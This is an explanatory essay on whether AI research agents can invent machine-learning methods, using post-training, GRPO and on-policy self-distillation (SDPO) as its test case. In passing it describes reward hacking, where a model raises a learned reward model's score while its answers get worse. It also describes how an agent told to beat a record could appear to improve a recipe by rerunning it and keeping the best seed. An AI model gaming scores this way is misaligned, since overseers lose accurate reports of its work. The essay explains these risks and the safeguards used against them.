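# Can frontier AI invent new machine-learning methods, or only solve well-posed problems?

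## What is post-training, and what does an AI research agent do?

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A machine-learning method specifies what a program computes, what it learns from, and how errors change it. Until recently, people devised these methods and computers only carried them out. Companies and academic groups now use language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do machine-learning research. The models write the code, run the experiments and often improve the result. People disagree about whether they can also invent methods. The most direct test so far concerns a method of post-training, one stage in making a language model.

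### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far. It generates a passage by choosing a token, appending it and repeating the process. The model learns to predict tokens during pretraining, when developers feed it text from the web, books and code. The researcher Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject that this text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

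Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text, an ability of limited use on its own. Lambert gives the example of a base model prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training answered in a full sentence and added the dates of Bush's two terms.

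Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text, to make it more useful or capable. It began fairly small. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had three stages and started from about ten thousand example answers (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). By 2024 an open recipe used about a million examples. Since then the computing has grown faster than the data. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, in which post-training rises from 5% of their computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. If these outside estimates are even roughly right, a better post-training method now applies to the largest share of the two companies' computing.

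### Demonstrations, rewards and teachers

The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions together with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the good answer. Formally, training minimises the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the good answer, and π is the probability the model assigns. This is next-token prediction again, on a chosen set of texts. It works well for teaching a model to answer in the expected form. Its obvious limit is that somebody, or some other model, must already have written the answers.

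Reinforcement learning drops that requirement. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody can write a formula for the reward for an ordinary chat reply, so developers usually train a second model to predict which of two replies people would prefer. These predictions are imperfect, so the first model can learn to raise its predicted score while its answers get worse. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward instead, by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the setting for most of what follows.

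The usual algorithm for it, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO deals with an old difficulty. A raw reward does not distinguish a good answer from an easy question, so the algorithm needs some estimate of the reward to expect. Earlier practice was to train a separate network to supply the estimate. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and takes the average reward of the group. The advantage of an answer is then the amount by which it beat its siblings, and Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, write it as

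Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

Take a group of four answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer is right, the mean is 0.25, and the four advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The other cases follow in the same way:

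| Right answers | Mean reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | none present |

In the top row, all four answers are wrong, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, no matter how close one attempt came. This is common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 96% of its groups of four will contain no right answer. With GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing from most groups on the problems where it has the most left to learn.

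A second weakness is that GRPO computes one advantage for the whole answer and applies it to every token. If a solution thousands of tokens long goes wrong in a single line of arithmetic, the update makes the correct steps less likely along with the wrong one.

GRPO's original formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In the group with one right answer, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so 0.75 and −0.25 become roughly 1.73 and −0.58. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two well-known successors on this point alone. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. The successors contain other changes too, but a small change can be enough for a method to get its own name. Under all three methods, the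 model learns nothing from a group in which every answer failed.

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher, usually a larger or better-trained model. Because the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, the student gets guidance at each step instead of a single score at the end. In the simplest version, the student trains on answers the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and being told only who won.

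On-policy distillation combines the two. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model being trained, and "on-policy" means that it trains on its own answers.) The student writes an answer, and the teacher grades every token of it. This can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the team behind Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. Starting from a similar model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on a mathematics competition after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. But anyone training a model to surpass all existing ones has no better model to use as the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues set out to solve this problem with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the model serves as its own teacher.

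### The research agent and its experiments

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. The software around the model passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output as text. Suppose someone gives an agent a working GRPO script and asks for higher accuracy on chemistry questions. The agent proposes a change, perhaps sampling eight answers per question instead of four, then edits the script and starts a training run. When the run ends, it reads the log, finds that accuracy rose by a point or that training became unstable, and decides whether to keep the change, drop it or combine it with another. It repeats this process until it runs out of time or money.

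Prime Intellect, which develops tools for training AI, has run agents this way on a language model's training recipe. It instructed them to bring the model's prediction error on held-out text below 3.28 in as few training steps as possible, never to stop or ask for input, and to "keep beating the current best". Each agent had a machine with eight GPUs, the processors used for nearly all AI training, and no internet access except the connection to its own model.

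The compute used in experiments of this sort is measured in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being the use of one GPU for one hour. Research on a new method can take far less compute than training a finished model. Lambert reports that the reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, an open model, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or about 150,000 GPU-hours. Each of the main runs in which Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could match SDPO without having seen it. Each agent could use up to 3,000 GPU-hours.

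A score means little without a baseline, which is the result of the existing method under the same conditions, and some idea of the noise, which is how much scores vary by chance. Training involves chance at many points, such as the order of the examples and the choice of each token when the model writes an answer. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and two runs of the same code with different seeds usually produce different scores. A finished model's score also varies from one evaluation to the next. Lambert reports in *Lecture 12* that the Olmo 3 team repeated each evaluation three times on 14 models during development. The standard deviation was 1.48 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.25 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

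The remedy is to repeat each run, which uses more of the budget. Hübotter and colleagues ran each configuration with three seeds, so one fair comparison point took 72 GPU-hours. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about forty points.

Repetition can also mislead if the experimenter keeps only the best run. If the noise is normally distributed and as large as Lambert reports for GPQA, the best of eight identical runs will on average score about two points too high. An agent told to beat the current record could therefore appear to improve a recipe just by rerunning it unchanged many times. Prime Intellect guards against this by running each claimed record eight times, on fixed seeds that the agent cannot alter, and requiring the mean to beat the target by a small margin.

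A test of invention can also mislead if its solution was in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it means that a high score may reflect memory. It often happens by accident. Lambert notes that several popular open training sets turned out to contain material from the benchmarks that developers used to judge the resulting models. The standard precaution is to search the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. That may work for exam questions, but ideas are harder to screen out, since a blog post can explain a training method without repeating any sentence from the original paper. It is safer to test a model whose knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, falls before the method was published. Its training data cannot include the paper, though it may well include the earlier work the method grew from. This protection is short-lived, since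 Owen and Bye found that newer models, released before the test was written up, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper.

### The question in concrete form

If the agent runs its GRPO script and most groups contain only wrong answers, it can sample more answers per question, remove the hardest questions, or rescale the advantages, and then keep whatever raises the score. Agents can tune an existing training recipe in this way. Could the agent also see that the trouble lies in learning from a single number per answer, and devise a recipe that uses another source of instruction, one found neither in the script nor in anything it read during training?

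*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on AI agents taking over AI research. Such progress would still depend on people whenever it needed a new recipe, unless agents could invent recipes as well as refine the ones they are given.

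## What separates inventing a method from solving a well-posed problem?

A problem is well-posed when someone has fixed three things before the work starts: the goal, the permitted moves and the test of success. The agents that Prime Intellect ran had a problem of this sort, with a record to beat, a training recipe they could change and a fixed procedure for confirming a new record. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, put the idea into symbols for a benchmark of innovation by AI agents. A task in their scheme has a problem P, a set S of solutions that an agent could submit, and a performance measure

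V(s) = C(s) · R(s)

where C(s) is 1 if the solution s obeys the rules and 0 if it does not, and R(s) is how well it does at the stated objective. A program can compute V for any submission, whatever the line of thought behind it.

A well-posed problem can still be hard. An open conjecture in mathematics, for example, is well-posed because the rules of proof are fixed and a program can check any formal proof. Zhang and colleagues therefore also sort problems by what people already know about them. A solved problem has a known best answer, an improvable problem has working answers but no known best one, and an exploratory problem has no working answer. Training recipes are improvable, which makes them convenient for testing agents, because there is always an existing result to beat and usually room for improvement.

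### What the inventor has to settle

Someone inventing a training method is given less to start with than someone solving a well-posed problem. In the GRPO script, where many groups contain only wrong answers, the inventor must first diagnose what is wrong with the existing method, which is much of the work. This includes deciding whether to improve final accuracy or reduce wasted computation. The inventor must also work out the possible changes, which range from using a different group size to abandoning rewards altogether. Then the inventor must choose a comparison to test whether the new method is better, and can easily choose one that favors it.

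Two terms will keep the outcomes apart. Optimisation-style progress means raising a given score by tuning, engineering and combining known techniques. Conceptual innovation means a new idea about what to compute or learn from, which opens options the existing recipe did not contain. If sampling eight answers per question instead of four raises accuracy, that is optimisation-style progress. SDPO, which changes what the model learns from, is at least a candidate for conceptual innovation. (Zhang and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for a very different method that only equals the best known score.)

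Well-posed problems can lead to new methods as well as optimisation-style progress. Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters), came out of a public contest with a fixed goal and a fixed test, and developers have since used it to train some very large models. The test that Owen and Bye describe also fixed the goal and the measure of success, yet it tests invention. Whether a well-posed problem leaves room for invention depends on the permitted moves. An agent given a list of options, say six learning rates and four batch sizes, can only choose among them. If the agent may instead use any program that runs within the budget, the problem is still well-posed, but the problem statement doesn't indicate where to look for a solution. Such an open-ended test can therefore measure invention, though it leaves out one part of research, deciding which problem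 is worth working on.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploring finds new ideas that the rules of an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, already allow. Transforming changes or drops one of those rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. In Boden's example of transforming, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. His proposal opened up aromatic chemistry, which chemists then explored for many years.

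Optimisation-style progress is mostly exploring, along with the more obvious kind of combining, while conceptual innovation is closest to transforming. An agent that only explores is still doing ordinary scientific work. Boden points out that exploring makes up the vast majority of what professional scientists do, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it.

Boden also distinguishes ideas by who they are new to. An idea is psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative (H-creative) if nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but not the other way round. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

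A reinvention test measures only whether an idea is new to the inventor. Owen and Bye say the models had to find an innovation that was "novel (to them)". A model that arrived at SDPO would have found a method that already existed. A model that matched SDPO's gain by another route might have found something historically new, but its share of the gain would be the same, and someone would have to search the literature to find out. This limitation matters little if the question is whether models can invent. Boden thinks anyone who wants to know how new ideas come about should study P-creativity, since the thinking is the same whether or not someone else had the idea first.

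Two reservations about reinvention tests remain. Boden would give the girl less credit if an adult had been encouraging her to speak in images and had mentioned one or two of the key ideas. A language model has read many such hints, including forerunners of the method it has to reinvent. The test's designers also choose a setting where they know an improvement is possible. In ordinary research, researchers don't know this in advance, and a good part of the skill is knowing which ideas to abandon.

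### Grades of depth in one contest

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has applied a graded version of this distinction between kinds of idea to real improvements. They come from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon and supplied Prime Intellect's task. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed prediction error on eight GPUs as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR's author read the code changes with the help of an AI coding assistant and graded each record by how non-obvious its idea was.

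| Grade | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Adopting a library, tuning a setting | Lowering a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size during training, in a ramp with three linear phases |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious application from another domain | Bigram Hash Embedding, which feeds information about pairs of tokens into every layer |
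| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

METR also recorded whether each idea was imported unchanged from a paper or library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the contest. This grading need not agree with the grading of depth. One record brought a 30% speedup, but METR counts it as shallow because the contributor had essentially just switched to a newly released library. Shallow and moderate records together produced a speedup of about 21x, out of 31x overall. Since speedups multiply, the deeper records, including Muon, contributed a factor of only about 1.5.

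The grades are one reader's judgement. An idea earns the top grade, breakthrough, only if others take it up, so nobody can award that grade on the day the idea appears. Muon would have been the same idea even if no large developer had ever tried it. The distinction between moderate and deep is therefore the useful one for judging what an agent has just produced.

### Four cases

The size of a gain is very weak evidence of invention, because tuning an existing method can improve training more than inventing a new one. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step, is one of the clearest cases of optimisation-style progress. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that, after 101 experiments, had raised the learning rate of the Muon optimizer from 0.002 to 0.0028 and made a few similar changes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find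 Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, long the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative made training more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for 1.2-billion-parameter models.

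An optimizer that a computer found by search is a harder case. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, treated optimizers as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They began with a population of a thousand programs, all of them AdamW. In each cycle the search drew two programs at random, copied the better one, made a random change to the copy, tested it on a small training task and discarded the oldest program in the population. After several rounds of this, and some simplification by the researchers, the result was an optimizer they named Lion. With g for the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), m for a running average of past gradients, v for a running average of their squares, η for the learning rate and λ for a constant that pulls each parameter w towards zero, the two rules are

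AdamW: w ← w − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + λw )

Lion: w ← w − η · ( sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw )

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lion takes only the sign of the averaged gradient, so apart from the pull towards zero every parameter moves by the same amount, and it has no need to store v.

It seems fairest to call Lion a borderline case of conceptual innovation. The process was optimisation from beginning to end, with a fixed score and a fixed set of functions. In the program that the search produced, before the final simplification, the central step is m/√(m²), a roundabout way of writing the sign of m. AdamW has m/√v in the same place, so the two steps differ only in what is under the root. Wen and colleagues class Lion as a variant of SignGD, a sign-based method from 2018. But Lion also drops a component that defined the whole family of optimizers it started from, and Chen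 and colleagues stress that earlier searches could not have found it because they did not allow changes to how the running average works. The process and the product need separate verdicts, because a blind search can turn up either a new mechanism or an old one. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents an evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates independently of Lion, a result that in Boden's terms is new only to the searcher.

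The transformer, the 2017 design that underlies nearly all current language models, is much easier to classify. Its predecessors processed text one token at a time while keeping a running summary. They already used attention, which lets a model draw directly on earlier parts of the text, but only as an addition to the summary. The transformer's designers removed the summary and kept attention. This is transformation in Boden's sense because it removed a rule that had defined the space, and no setting of the old design's parameters would have produced it. METR cites a finding that the biggest efficiency gains have come from innovations, including the transformer, whose benefits grow with scale.

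The last case is a known technique carried into a new setting. U-net is a network for images in which shortcut connections link early layers to late ones, and one speedrun record applied this pattern to a transformer that predicts text. METR classes the idea as adapted. The agent in *AutoResearch-RL* also added a known technique to a recipe that lacked it: QK-norm, which keeps attention stable by rescaling its inputs. But QK-norm had been developed for transformers, and speedrun contestants had used it long before. Carrying a technique over can range from routine to deep, depending on how much the two settings have in common and how much has to change.

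### Where the boundary blurs

Boden concedes that exploring and transforming have no clear-cut boundary, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, makes this difficulty more precise by separating the rules that define a space, the technique a particular person or program uses to search it, and the standards for judging what the search finds. A change of rules might add only one unimportant idea to the space, which would be a lesser achievement than finding an idea everyone else had missed under the existing rules. Wiggins also shows that transforming a space amounts to exploring a larger one, the space of possible rules.

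Whether an idea counts as a transformation thus depends on the space one starts from. Lion breaks a rule of the family of optimizers around AdamW, but it was already one of the possible programs that could be built from 45 functions. Boden says one must judge in each case whether the change of rule is superficial or fundamental. This is sensible, but it turns a difference in kind into one of degree and leaves open who should judge.

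Wiggins's separation of rules from technique is more helpful for research agents. An agent that may write any training code has every possible training method in its space, including SDPO. If it spends its budget trying out learning rates, it is limited by its technique rather than by the rules. Wiggins calls this "generative uninspiration," meaning that good ideas exist within the rules but the searcher's technique does not lead to them.

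### Is all invention recombination?

One might object that this distinction rests on an idealized view of human inventors, since the parts of any method turn out to have precedents when examined closely. Attention existed before the transformer. Bigram Hash Embedding, which METR grades as deep and counts as invented, combines a 2017 word-hashing technique with ideas from a recent DeepSeek design. If invention is only recombination, and agents routinely recombine known techniques, then agents already invent and differ from human inventors only in how much they invent.

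The objection is right that finding the parts of an agent's method in earlier papers does not show that the method is unoriginal, since the same test would disqualify most human work. But its conclusion does not follow, because combinations are easy to produce and good ones are rare. Before their evolutionary search, Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs, and the best of them was significantly worse than AdamW. Boden argued in 2009 that the rarity of good combinations made combining the hardest of the three forms for a computer, since any program can put two ideas together but few can produce combinations that are often worth having. Part of her reason was that no program had an adult's store of knowledge. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but this does not settle whether they can tell which combinations are promising.

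Recombinations also differ in how obvious they are to someone who knows the existing recipe. Any well-read practitioner would try adding QK-norm to a small transformer in the first week. Taking a wiring pattern from image networks is less expected, and giving up the running summary that everyone's models depended on is less expected still. Patent offices have long required that an invention not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art". Boden mentions that a chip design by an AI program had met this standard by the early 1980s. The standard is hard to apply in hindsight, and the size of a code change is no substitute for it. Lion's central step is a small edit to AdamW, but AdamW had been in use for years before a search found that edit.

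### Criteria that can be checked

Invention has four signs that researchers can inspect, though nobody can observe how unexpected an idea was. The first is a new mechanism, meaning a change in what the program computes or learns from. A researcher can test for one by removing the supposed novelty, retuning everything else and seeing whether the gain disappears. Bug repairs should be excluded. In one run of *CliffSearch* (2026), a system in which agents evolve theories and code together, a candidate optimizer improved on its parent by repairing a bug, and the system's reviewer gave it three out of five for originality and held it back as a repair. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for method invention, guards against other substitutes for a new mechanism. An agent may edit only the component under study, settings such as the number of training passes must stay within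 protected ranges, and the evaluator rejects models with too many parameters.

A new method should also beat a tuned baseline. According to Wen and colleagues, many of the twofold speedups reported for new optimizers reflect a badly tuned AdamW. Lyu and colleagues supply at least three strong human baselines for every task in their benchmark, and each baseline must reproduce its published performance in the same code before the task is included. A method may deserve leniency if it has a different benefit. For example, Lion stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, and the memory saving is worth having even if the two are equally fast.

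A new method's gain should also carry over to other settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, raises this as the main question about any optimizer found by searching on small tasks. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when their target tasks could be more than ten thousand times larger than their search tasks. In many runs, the score on the small tasks kept rising while performance on larger ones got worse. Lyu and colleagues test every method in at least three settings and take the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0 overall instead of the 0.6 an ordinary average would give.

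The remaining criterion is the absence of a close precedent. *OPTScientist* (2026), another system in which agents search for optimizers, includes a reviewing agent that scores novelty separately from performance. Zhang and colleagues define the novelty of a legal solution as its distance from the nearest known one,

N(s) = min D(s, h), taken over all known solutions h

and have an AI judge estimate the distance D. The weak point is the list of known solutions. They compile it from leaderboards and papers, and a method that someone published elsewhere will look new if it is missing from the list. In a reinvention test the list has to be different: it should contain whatever the model could have read before its knowledge cutoff, and it should leave out the human method that the model is trying to match.

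## How does on-policy self-distillation work, and how new was it?

On-policy self-distillation trains a model on its own answers, using a second copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher has the same parameters as the student, or nearly the same, but its prompt contains extra information. In SDPO this information comes from the student's own attempts: an error message, a failed test, or a correct answer that the model wrote to the same question on another try. As most users of coding assistants have seen, a model can often find the fault in a program it has just written once the error message is in its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues relied on this ability.

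### One training step

In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Acting as the student, it writes several answers (eight per question in the main runs). Suppose one of them contains the line `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The environment, meaning whatever checks the answer, then returns feedback in words, in this case an instruction not to include n. In the coding experiments, the feedback resembled an error report from a programming-practice website, with the type of error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it.

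The training program now builds a prompt for the teacher from the question, a correct answer from the same group (or the error report if there is none), and a request to solve the original question correctly, in that order. The program then adds the student's answer word for word, as though the teacher were writing it. The teacher only computes the probability of each possible next token at each position in that answer, given the feedback. A model can do this for a whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing one, so a step of SDPO takes only slightly longer than a step of GRPO.

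Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so given the feedback, `range(1, n` should be followed by a closing bracket, and the `+ 1` is a mistake. Hübotter and colleagues ran this example with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The teacher's probabilities dropped at the mistake and hardly changed elsewhere, although nobody had given it a correct solution. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's prompt never includes the feedback, so the student has to learn to give the answer it would have given with the feedback on its first attempt.

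### The loss and the advantage

To move one set of probabilities towards another, the training program needs a measure of how far apart they are. SDPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where i runs over the possible next tokens, p is the student's distribution and q the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Writing sₜ for the question plus the answer up to position t, and f for the feedback, the loss is

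L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | sₜ) ‖ sg[ π_θ(· | sₜ, f) ] )

The student and teacher share the same parameters θ, so training could reduce the loss by moving the student towards the teacher, which is the aim, or by moving the teacher towards the student, which would amount to learning to ignore feedback. The stop-gradient, written sg, prevents the latter by making the training software treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed when it calculates how to change θ.

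Differentiating the loss gives an update of the same form as GRPO's, with a different advantage for each candidate token v:

Aₜ(v) = ln [ π_θ(v | sₜ, f) / π_θ(v | sₜ) ]

Suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.6 and the closing bracket 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The plus sign's advantage is then ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79. The last column of the table gives GRPO's values for a wrong answer in a group of four with one right answer.

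| Token | Student | Teacher | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def`, at the start | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+` | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.25 |
| `)` in place of `+` | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.81 | none, since the model did not write it |

The two SDPO advantages at this position, weighted by the student's probabilities, average 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 ≈ −0.75, which is the negative of the KL divergence. Following these advantages is therefore the same as reducing the loss. GRPO penalises `def` as much as the plus sign, and it can reward the closing bracket only once the model writes it. SDPO assigns values to the most likely alternatives at every position (20 in the coding runs).

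An error report also gives the teacher useful information when every answer in the group has failed, a case in which GRPO gets no learning signal. But if the environment returns only right or wrong, SDPO has to use a correct answer from the group as feedback. If the group has none, the teacher has no more information than the student.

### The original results

Hübotter and colleagues tested coding on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO, and 48.8% after training with SDPO, averaged over three seeds. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The GRPO baseline included several published improvements, and two related algorithms did no better. When they averaged SDPO's advantages into a single value per answer, it still beat GRPO, but by less. Some of the gain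 therefore comes from the richer information and some from assigning it to particular tokens.

When the environment returned only a score, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. These runs covered four sciences and tool use, starting from Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, again with three seeds. The results were very uneven. Roughly two-thirds of SDPO's lead comes from one combination, Olmo on chemistry, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. When Hübotter and colleagues tuned each method separately for each task, GRPO's score there rose to 67.7%, which halved the gap. In biology, GRPO was about three points ahead with both models.

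The benefit also depends on how well the model can use what is in its prompt. SDPO's lead on the coding problems grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A further experiment applied SDPO to one hard problem at a time. On nine of the coding problems, Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 tries. Given 2,750 tries, SDPO found one in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The teacher's initial accuracy was zero on all nine problems, yet its token-by-token corrections were still useful, which is the best evidence that SDPO does more than copy solutions the model already has. However, SDPO needed only modestly fewer tries to find a first solution, averaging 1,739 compared with 2,180 for independent sampling.

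### From the formula to a working method

The formula alone would not have produced these numbers. Because the teacher shares the student's parameters, it changes whenever the student does, and errors can feed back on themselves. With the teacher left unrestrained in this way, accuracy on the coding problems peaked at 36.1%, well below GRPO's 41.2%, and training eventually diverged. Hübotter and colleagues compared three ways of holding the teacher steady:

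| Teacher | Best accuracy within 90 steps |
|---|---|
| Current student, unrestrained | 36.1% |
| Frozen at the initial parameters | 48.8% |
| Slow-moving average of the student | 49.3% |
| Blend of initial and current predictions | 50.6% |

At each step, the moving average gives the teacher's old parameters a weight of 99% and the student's a weight of 1%. The science runs also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. The wording of the teacher's prompt took some experimentation. Quoting the student's failed attempt in it tied the teacher to the same approach, and the student's accuracy after 60 steps was 44.5%, compared with 48.3% without the quote.

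Hübotter conceived the project in summer 2025 and worked on it full-time, with ten co-authors by the end. Someone who had the right idea, wrote the loss in its plainest form and ran it once would have seen it do worse than the baseline, and might reasonably have dropped it. This obstacle is easy to overstate, because ordinary distillation uses a frozen teacher anyway, and freezing the teacher recovers nearly all of the gain. Still, the inventor has to suspect that the execution is at fault before giving up on the idea.

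### Where the parts came from

The idea of a teacher with information the student never gets is much older than language models. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed learning with privileged information, meaning information available during training but not afterwards. For example, a pathologist's report could help a program learn to read scans even though new scans arrive without one. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) cites their paper. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, recounts that later work showed distillation to be a special case of this framework. It also describes a warning from robotics that a student imitating a teacher who acts on hidden information can learn a provably poor strategy, because it copies the actions without the reasons for them.

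The idea reached language models in 2022 with context distillation. Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong had a model answer with extra text in its prompt, then trained the same model to give those answers without the text. Developers used this mainly to build fixed instructions into a model. From 2023 several groups applied it to feedback on individual answers, but they trained the student on text the teacher wrote. Hübotter and colleagues tried a version of this on the coding problems and scored 42.7%, barely better than GRPO.

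The other half came from on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher model scores it. The method goes back to a 2010 imitation-learning algorithm, and two groups applied it to language models in 2023. Thinking Machines describes a token's advantage as the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. SDPO's formula is the same, except that Thinking Machines uses a larger model as the teacher.

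| Method | Who writes the training text | Who is the teacher | What only the teacher has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Teacher | Larger model | Greater ability |
| Context distillation | Teacher | Same model | Instructions or examples |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Larger model | Greater ability |
| SDPO | Student | Same model | Feedback on this attempt |

SDPO fills the one nearly empty cell in this two-by-two table. Hübotter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wentse Chen and colleagues, which they regard as concurrent, that applied on-policy self-distillation to small grid worlds where the feedback was a single score. Their account of the idea's origin also fits the table. They were inspired to have the model teach itself when one of them, Lejs Behric, remarked in discussion on how precisely a strong teacher assigns credit in distillation.

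How new SDPO was therefore depends on the starting point. It is a conceptual innovation for someone starting from a GRPO script, but someone who knew the distillation literature of 2025 would recognize a combination of two known methods, which Boden would call combining rather than transforming. On METR's scale, it seems to fall between moderate and deep. It was a bigger change than any setting of GRPO's parameters, but a smaller one than the transformer.

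### Who else had the idea in January 2026

Two other papers appeared in the same month with very similar methods. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), from UCLA, the University of Hong Kong and Meta, called their method On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). The teacher's prompt contains the worked solution from the training set, and one version uses the same token-level advantage as SDPO. They ran into a different instability. The teacher's and student's predictions differed far more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones, so the stylistic words dominated the training. To address this, they capped how much any one token could contribute to the loss. In their tests with Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD beat GRPO after the same number of steps, although OPSD generated at most 1,024 tokens per answer and GRPO generated up to about 16,000.

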